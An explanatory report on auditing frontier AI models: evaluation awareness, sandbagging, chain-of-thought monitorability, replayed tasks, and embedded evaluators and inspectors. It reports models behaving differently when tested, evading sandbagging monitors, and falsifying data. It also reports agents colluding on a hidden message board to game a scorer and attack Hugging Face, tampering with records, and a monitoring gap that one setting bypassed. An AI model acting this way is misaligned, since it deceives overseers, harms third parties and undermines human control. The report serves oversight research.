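The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which kind each record was. They chose up to five questions for each model by trying out combinations on a fifth of the records. The AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest.

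These scores depend on how the researchers ask. Using the same questions for every model lowered the score by up to 0.08. The models were also more likely to judge a real conversation as real if Claude had written the AI's side of it, and which AI wrote that side explained about 11% of the variation in their judgements. A developer that used another company's conversations for comparison could therefore get a misleading score. Asking a model also can't show whether it would have thought about a test unprompted.

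Testers can instead read the chain of thought and count how often the model mentions a test unprompted, but this misses whatever the model recognises and doesn't write down. In UK AISI results that Anthropic published, Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in 2.3% of simulated interactions, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An auditor who counted only these mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen. But when AISI asked the models which of two conversations was the test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the older models.

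Probes can detect signs of evaluation awareness even when a model's answers show none. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six open-weight models tested, the probe distinguished ordinary chat messages from test questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers did (correlation below 0.19).

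The result may partly be an artifact of the probe. Test questions differ from chat messages in style and subject, so the probe could respond to text that looks like an exam even if the model doesn't infer that it is being tested. Picking the best layer also overstates the probe's accuracy, since it did worse than chance at several layers.

### Rates in recent models

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The summary of a later talk, Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), also gives 20.6% for experimental models but attributes the lower figure to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That attribution is hard to reconcile with another Apollo finding, cited by Li and colleagues, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being evaluated in up to a third of some runs.

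Figures from 2026 vary with the test as well as the model. Those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Test | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI's simulated work at an AI company | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" effort | 41.1% |
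| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks | 9.6% |

Anthropic says in its summary for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voices awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but the summary gives no single rate.

Apollo, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo had received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. The system card says that this testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

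UK AISI did report a result after testing an early version of the same model for three days. It found no sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned a test in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions, so Apollo's scenarios may have looked more artificial. If a model recognizes one evaluator's tests too often for the results to be useful, another evaluator's tests may still be worth running.

Apollo did publish results for Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not "substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment, because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo also had only three days to test it.

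There is less evidence of sandbagging in commercial models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of checking 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for signs of deliberate failure, and researchers who read the suspicious ones found no explicit case. They also looked at tests on which later versions of the model did much worse than earlier ones, and found nothing of concern. Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging that a model doesn't put into words "could easily go undetected", and the auditors in UK AISI's games did miss a model that sandbagged this way.

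A model can also distort a test's results by wrongly guessing what the test measures. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in about 70% of those samples it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. The score then reflects the model's response to its mistaken idea of the test.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Auditors detect much of this behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how reliably a reader can tell from that reasoning what the model is doing and why. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A year later, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability in Astra.

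OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in two kinds of task because Astra gave plausible reasons that left out what had influenced it.

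Astra can also control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models exam questions and told them how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for its own purposes, which makes the text weaker evidence. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, it could evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

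Most of these worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that it is able to but are weak evidence that it tends to do so uninstructed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning missed almost nothing.

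OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has more control over its reasoning than before, but is fairly confident that the new architecture is not the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the same design further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Most important for auditors, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that they need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

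### More realistic tests and replayed work

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. Anthropic monitored Opus 4.6's activations during training and found signs of test recognition in about one in 1,000 transcripts. Some of these came from broken tasks that testers can fix, such as an empty database or a false theorem to prove. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic relied for that model on pilot use inside the company and on sandboxes that it believes the model could not distinguish from real use.

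That belief needs checking for each new model, because newer models are better at spotting tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated work as research assistants in an AI company, and tested whether the models sabotaged safety research and whether they could tell the scenario from real use. Realism also has limits. A chance to do something catastrophic may look suspicious however realistic the rest of the scenario is, and a test on the live internet can harm real people.

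Developers can replay real work instead of inventing test scenarios. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write their own. Another model simulated the responses of any software they used. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour.

The replay was not perfectly realistic. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of the replays, while the models in the original traffic had done so in 0.76% of cases. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the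 improvement, but Astra may have been aware without writing it down.

Replays may also contain clues that developers can't easily remove. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of conversations with new ones, and the judges' scores still depended on which company's model had written the original. A replay also covers only situations that people have already put a model in. Anthropic reran 9,000 of its employees' past coding requests with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. At best, this result rules out a sabotage rate above about 0.03% for requests of that kind, and few of them may have given the model a reason to sabotage anything.

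### Steering, training and deployment logs

An auditor with white-box access can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested by steering its activations. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding it reduced it, which fits Anthropic's steering results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If a model behaves worse once it no longer seems to recognise the test, the original result was probably too favourable.

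Steering results are less dependable when the model's behaviour does not change. Heidari and colleagues made models mention tests more often by steering them towards recognising tests, but steering them away did not reliably reduce the mentions. The models seldom mentioned tests anyway, so there was little to reduce. Strong steering made one model return empty answers. The steering direction may also represent other things, such as general caution, so removing it could cause misbehaviour that the model would never show in ordinary use.

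Auditors can counter sandbagging by training the model on correct answers. This worked on both sandbagging models in UK AISI's games, but it might fail on a model that resists the training. It doesn't help auditors learn how a model tends to behave, because training the model on good or bad conduct would change the behavior they want to measure.

Finally, auditors can compare test results with logs of real use. If a model deletes files without permission in one of 1,000 real tasks but never in 10,000 similar tests, the tests are failing to capture that behaviour. In a risk report that METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic used monitoring of pilot use, simulated tests and interpretability to argue that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous hidden goals. METR has since proposed a way to analyse developers' internal incidents, including whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

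Logs of public use come too late to inform the decision to release a model, so pilot use inside the company is valuable. The logs also contain only what the monitors catch, and those monitors often rely on the model's written reasoning. A model waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave would leave no sign of this in the logs until the opportunity came. Because the developer holds the logs, an outsider has to get access to them and check that they are complete.

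### Whether behavioural audits are still worth doing

Critics of behavioural tests worry most about a case that Apollo Research describes, in which a deceptive model recognises the test, appears harmless and behaves differently after release. Good test results from such a model would be worthless. The critical essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* argues that Apollo's failure to reach a verdict on Opus 4.6 should have caused alarm, but that Anthropic treated it as a minor detail.

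Defenders of behavioural tests reply that a model's awareness of being tested undermines reassuring results more than alarming ones. As an invented example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and uses a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 1% of safe ones. If dangerous models recognise the test and behave well 80% of the time, the test catches only 18% of them.

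| | Chance the model is dangerous if it passes | Chance the model is dangerous if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No model recognises the test | 1% | 91% |
| Dangerous models usually recognise it and behave | 8% | 67% |

If unsafe models can recognise the test, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate of the probability that a model is unsafe only from 10% to 8%, while a failure still raises it to 67%. This assumes that safe models rarely fail. If safe models also recognised the test, treated it as a game and failed 10% of the time, a failure would raise the estimate only to about 17%.

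In UK AISI's tests, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, but it often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. AISI says that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the results are notably weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. However, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then went beyond their task. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks its environment is simulated is therefore dangerous if it can be wrong about that.

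Awareness of being tested may also change behaviour less than critics fear. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied, and another in which models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on what they did. The steering experiments suggest a larger effect in some models. A small average effect across many models gives a regulator little reassurance, since the one model that behaves very differently in tests may be the dangerous one.

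A regulator can act on bad behavior in a test after checking that the model wasn't just doing what it thought the test called for, and can act on a demonstrated ability after ruling out cheating. It should give good behavior little weight unless the developer can show that the model couldn't tell the test from real use, or that logs of real use show the same behavior.

A model that misbehaves less in tests may only have become better at avoiding detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaves less in most of OpenAI's tests and reasons in a way that is harder to monitor.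 Better training could explain the drop in misbehaviour, and OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't show whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only its ability to avoid detection, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

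## Inspectors and evaluators inside the company

Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and test other models, often long before releasing them to the public. An evaluator who tests the finished model shortly before release arrives too late to examine this internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of what could go wrong before then: a model might start a group of agents that nobody in the company knows about, or interfere with the training of its successor. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for weeks or months with access to its systems and staff, could look for such problems as they happen.

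### What tests of a finished model miss

Bad behaviour can appear during training and then become hidden. A model might at first write in its reasoning that it is working around its instructions, and later learn to do so without writing it down. An evaluator who compares checkpoints could notice the change, but the final checkpoint alone may not reveal it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes a case in which standard tests missed a problem. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a model that had learned to chase high scores, yet the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

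Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to evade part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting changed the label on an agent's activity, which was then no longer monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider who could only question the model might never have found it.

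### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cyber test. Apollo argues, largely correctly, that tests of a finished model could not have caught this attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. But the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR had found an unusual amount of cheating in June. That evaluation gave some warning of the tendency to cheat, though not of what hundreds of agents would do once they could communicate.

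On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

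1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

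#### What the investigators could establish

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

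The investigation also changed the account of why the agents did it. OpenAI's explanation, as The Decoder summarised it in July, was that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The test contributed to this. By its designers' estimate, about 30 to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat.

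OpenAI had planned for two days on site, and the extra four made a large difference. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on their third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It turned out to be the name of an agent, and usually referred to one of the main organisers.

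They could also check whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same check whenever a developer chooses which records to hand over.

#### What they could not establish

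The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but not change the circumstances to see whether the model would do it again.

They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. Some records were unreliable because agents had tampered with them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, apparently all in small experiments, and METR can't rule out that it missed subtler changes.

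Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third made a plainly deceptive act sound harmless. METR did not catch any of the agents lying, but it isn't confident that it would have. Investigators of similar incidents will probably face the same problem.

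The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their breach of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the agreed period ended on 13 July. A regulator deciding whether the company could safely carry on would need answers to most of these questions.

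### Who decides what evaluators publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

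However, METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected what it wrote and redacted. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but readers can't tell which passages this concern affected.

METR had described similar pressures in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any could leave the project without METR telling the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing the results. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

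CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes even tighter terms of access. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the computers the researchers used stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

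| Assessment in 2026 | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|
| METR, four companies (February–March) | No approval of the public report, but each company could redact its non-public information or withdraw silently |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring (July–August) | Summary only; OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had |
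| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack (July–August) | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could say whether important material was missing |

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a permanent outside team with desks in its offices, company laptops and the same permissions as its internal risk assessors. He said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could ask them to remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

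The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks said. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened in talks with some evaluators.

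Anthropic replied that evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications if it has worked with them before. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. New firms therefore have the least freedom, and they may also be the least inclined to protect the company.

OpenAI redacts confidential information from evaluators' reports, but said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. Evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The terms of the monitoring test that summer had been stricter.

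Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

### Apollo's four months at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give each organisation a different job. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run and will also assess monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will do the interpretability work.

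Apollo's terms are the best documented. Mowshowitz quotes its announcement that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. The team will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
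4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

This design follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because models that can plan subversion without readable reasoning may leave records that show no sign of it. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so Apollo may find the detection claim the hardest to settle.

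In the first stage, Apollo will get selected models, including unreleased ones, along with checkpoints, training data, test results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. It will also get computing power for its own tests. OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, the companies had not announced a start date.

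Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules on interviews are more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes Apollo's reports depend on written records, even though staff are most useful to an auditor when they know something nobody wrote down.

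Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it with OpenAI involved.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such work runs, though he has reason to be critical of his former employer.

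Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The company replied to critics that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

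Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of credible evaluators, especially since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but says the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support him, since an employee who could talk freely only to approved colleagues and had no Slack access would struggle to do an ordinary job.

### Proposals for stronger terms

Charnock and colleagues at GovAI set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment begins. The table compares their recommendations with what companies agreed to in 2026.

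| Question | GovAI's recommendation | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and alignment | Apollo: subversion in training, testing and internal use |
| How do they gather evidence? | Systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees doing similar work | Apollo: selected models and data, and approved staff |
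| How long do they stay? | Permanently | Six days for the Hugging Face attack; four months for Apollo |
| When do they come? | Continuous presence, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes | By agreement with the developer |
| What terms protect them? | Access rights, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | Negotiated separately by each evaluator |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Apollo: two reports |
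| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board, and eventually the government | METR's report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure |

Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent team of evaluators inside the company because developers constantly change their models, tools and monitors. If reviews were only occasional, a developer could also invite evaluators only when it expected a good result. Unannounced visits would solve this but are hard to arrange, since the developer has to vet visitors and may have to interrupt a large training run. The main danger of a permanent team is that it grows too close to the people it assesses. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the evaluator's organisation who don't work at the developer should regularly review the team's findings.

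Developers also worry about lawsuits, because a court can order an evaluator to hand over its records. A US court once made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. California is suing OpenAI, which gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to limit what outsiders write down. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about such orders where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They accept that some legal risk will remain, since assessments are meant to find problems.

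The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, is stricter about independence. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings. They want developers to admit several organisations with different expertise, let them speak directly to the board, and protect them from retaliation, including the loss of funding. They also want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees and to be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.

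Apollo's agreement comes close to meeting the condition on redaction, but not those on access or private conversations. Checking whether Faculty meets the condition on other business would require looking at whatever work Accenture does for Anthropic.

More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Many other signatories run organisations that would do the evaluating, including Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms under which, according to Mother Jones, it has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Transluce may reasonably have preferred limited access to none, but its acceptance shows how little an evaluator can insist on when the developer is free to choose another.

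### Inspectors whom the company cannot refuse

The law gives federal inspectors access to American nuclear plants and large banks, and the regulator chooses whom to send, so the companies do not negotiate these terms. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets. A meat plant cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

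Inspectors who stay at a site get to know its systems, so they can investigate an incident immediately and later check whether the repairs worked. METR and Redwood, by contrast, began their August investigation at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack, spent part of it learning how OpenAI had built the datasets, and had no mandate to examine the repairs.

Regulators have rules to stop inspectors from becoming too friendly with the companies they inspect. The nuclear regulator rotates its inspectors between sites, and some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. AI evaluators could adopt similar rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a waiting period should also cover jobs at the developer's competitors, which would address developers' fears about trade secrets. Rotation and waiting periods would both be harder to apply in AI because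 so few people can do the evaluations.

Banks also protect confidential information during inspections. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank and have read-only access to its systems. OpenAI's supervised visits and company-owned computers are comparable precautions, but a bank, unlike OpenAI, cannot use such precautions as a reason to keep inspectors out.

Some inspectorates are less independent. Countries can reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets, and can send officials to accompany those they accept. This is a precedent for OpenAI's approval of team members, but the agency needs the consent of the sovereign states it inspects, and governments don't need a company's consent in the same way.

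A resident inspector can also report a problem to a regulator with legal powers. An embedded evaluator can usually only tell the developer's management and publish a report, so redacting that report can remove the main pressure on the company to act. But AI evaluators mostly lack the detailed technical rules that nuclear inspectors check plants against, so a law that put inspectors in AI companies now would give them access before anyone had agreed on what counts as a violation.

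AI companies have begun to discuss legislation. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has published a second essay with a five-part plan for AI laws, along with steps that Anthropic has already taken. The EU's AI Act does not provide for resident inspectors, and under the Illinois law on annual audits, developers will hire their own auditors. For now, OpenAI can decide whether to invite Apollo back after its four months are over.

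## The skills and number of inspectors required

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine one kind of risk. A regulator that wanted similar work done at every leading developer each year would need dozens of people with skills that AI companies pay far more for. Governments already employ some people with these skills, but the largest group works for UK AISI, which has no legal power over developers.

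### What each specialist does

An audit draws on so many kinds of evidence that no one person could judge it all.

| Role | Task in an audit | Mistake the team could make without them |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Run the model, build the software around it and train it further | Taking a sandbagging or badly equipped model for a weak one |
| Interpretability researchers | Read activations and test whether a suspicious signal affects behaviour | Treating the word "fake" in a readout as a confession |
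| Cybersecurity specialists | Build simulated networks, attack safeguards and look for gaps in the monitoring of internal agents | Dismissing two small flaws that combine into a serious one |
| Biologists and chemists | Write test questions and judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory | Mistaking a fluent answer for a correct one |
| Statisticians | Decide how many runs a test needs and what the result can support | Claiming a very low failure rate from a few hundred related runs |
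| Security staff | Protect the weights, the test questions and the auditors' computers | Leaking the model or the questions |
| Lawyers | Draft information requests, negotiate redactions and defend decisions in court | Losing a sound case on procedure |
| Investigators | Interview staff and reconstruct events from logs | Accepting the company's own selection of records |

A team of six can't include every kind of specialist, so some people have to fill two roles and others join only when needed. A team may need a biologist full-time while it writes and grades questions, but hardly at all while it reads training logs. A regulator with several teams could keep its biologists, lawyers and security staff in a central group that serves every team.

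The right mix of skills depends on the regulator's powers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the government renamed it this autumn as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, frontier model assessment, and partnerships. None of the descriptions mentions interpretability or investigating incidents inside companies, and CAISI has no power to demand the access that either would require. The AI Office, whose fines companies can challenge in court, has been recruiting legal officers and paralegals as well as technology specialists, according to Forkast.

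### Pay, citizenship and slow recruitment

Machine-learning engineers and interpretability researchers are probably the hardest to hire. The best preparation for auditing a frontier model is to have trained or studied one, and most people who have done so work for a handful of companies. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025), the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU officials pay little tax, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million.

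American government pay is higher but still far below the industry's. IFP, a think tank, bases its estimates for CAISI on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It thinks senior researchers would need more, which NIST can pay under special rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants to recruit them for "tours of duty".

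Short postings would make low pay easier to accept, since an engineer might give up a company salary for two years but not for a career. They would suit building tests better than inspecting, because a regulator can keep a test after the engineer who built it leaves, but a departing inspector takes along much of what they learned about a developer's systems. Someone who expects to return to the industry also has a reason not to upset a future employer.

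Recruitment at the AI Office has also been slow. Transformer reports that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who helps with model evaluations, closed in December 2024, but that post and the post of head of the safety unit were both still vacant in autumn 2025. By August 2026, the European Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser.

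The Office can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of the best move to the United States or to European cities other than Brussels. CAISI accepts only US citizens and expects them to work in person, in Washington or San Francisco.

UK AISI has fewer of these problems. It can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs and pays more than usual civil service rates. About two years after its 2023 launch, it had around 250 staff, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. Britain was recruiting in the same market as the EU, so the shortage of talent can't fully explain the AI Office's difficulties. Pay and hiring rules probably explain much of the difference,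 although some researchers may also prefer studying models to enforcing a law.

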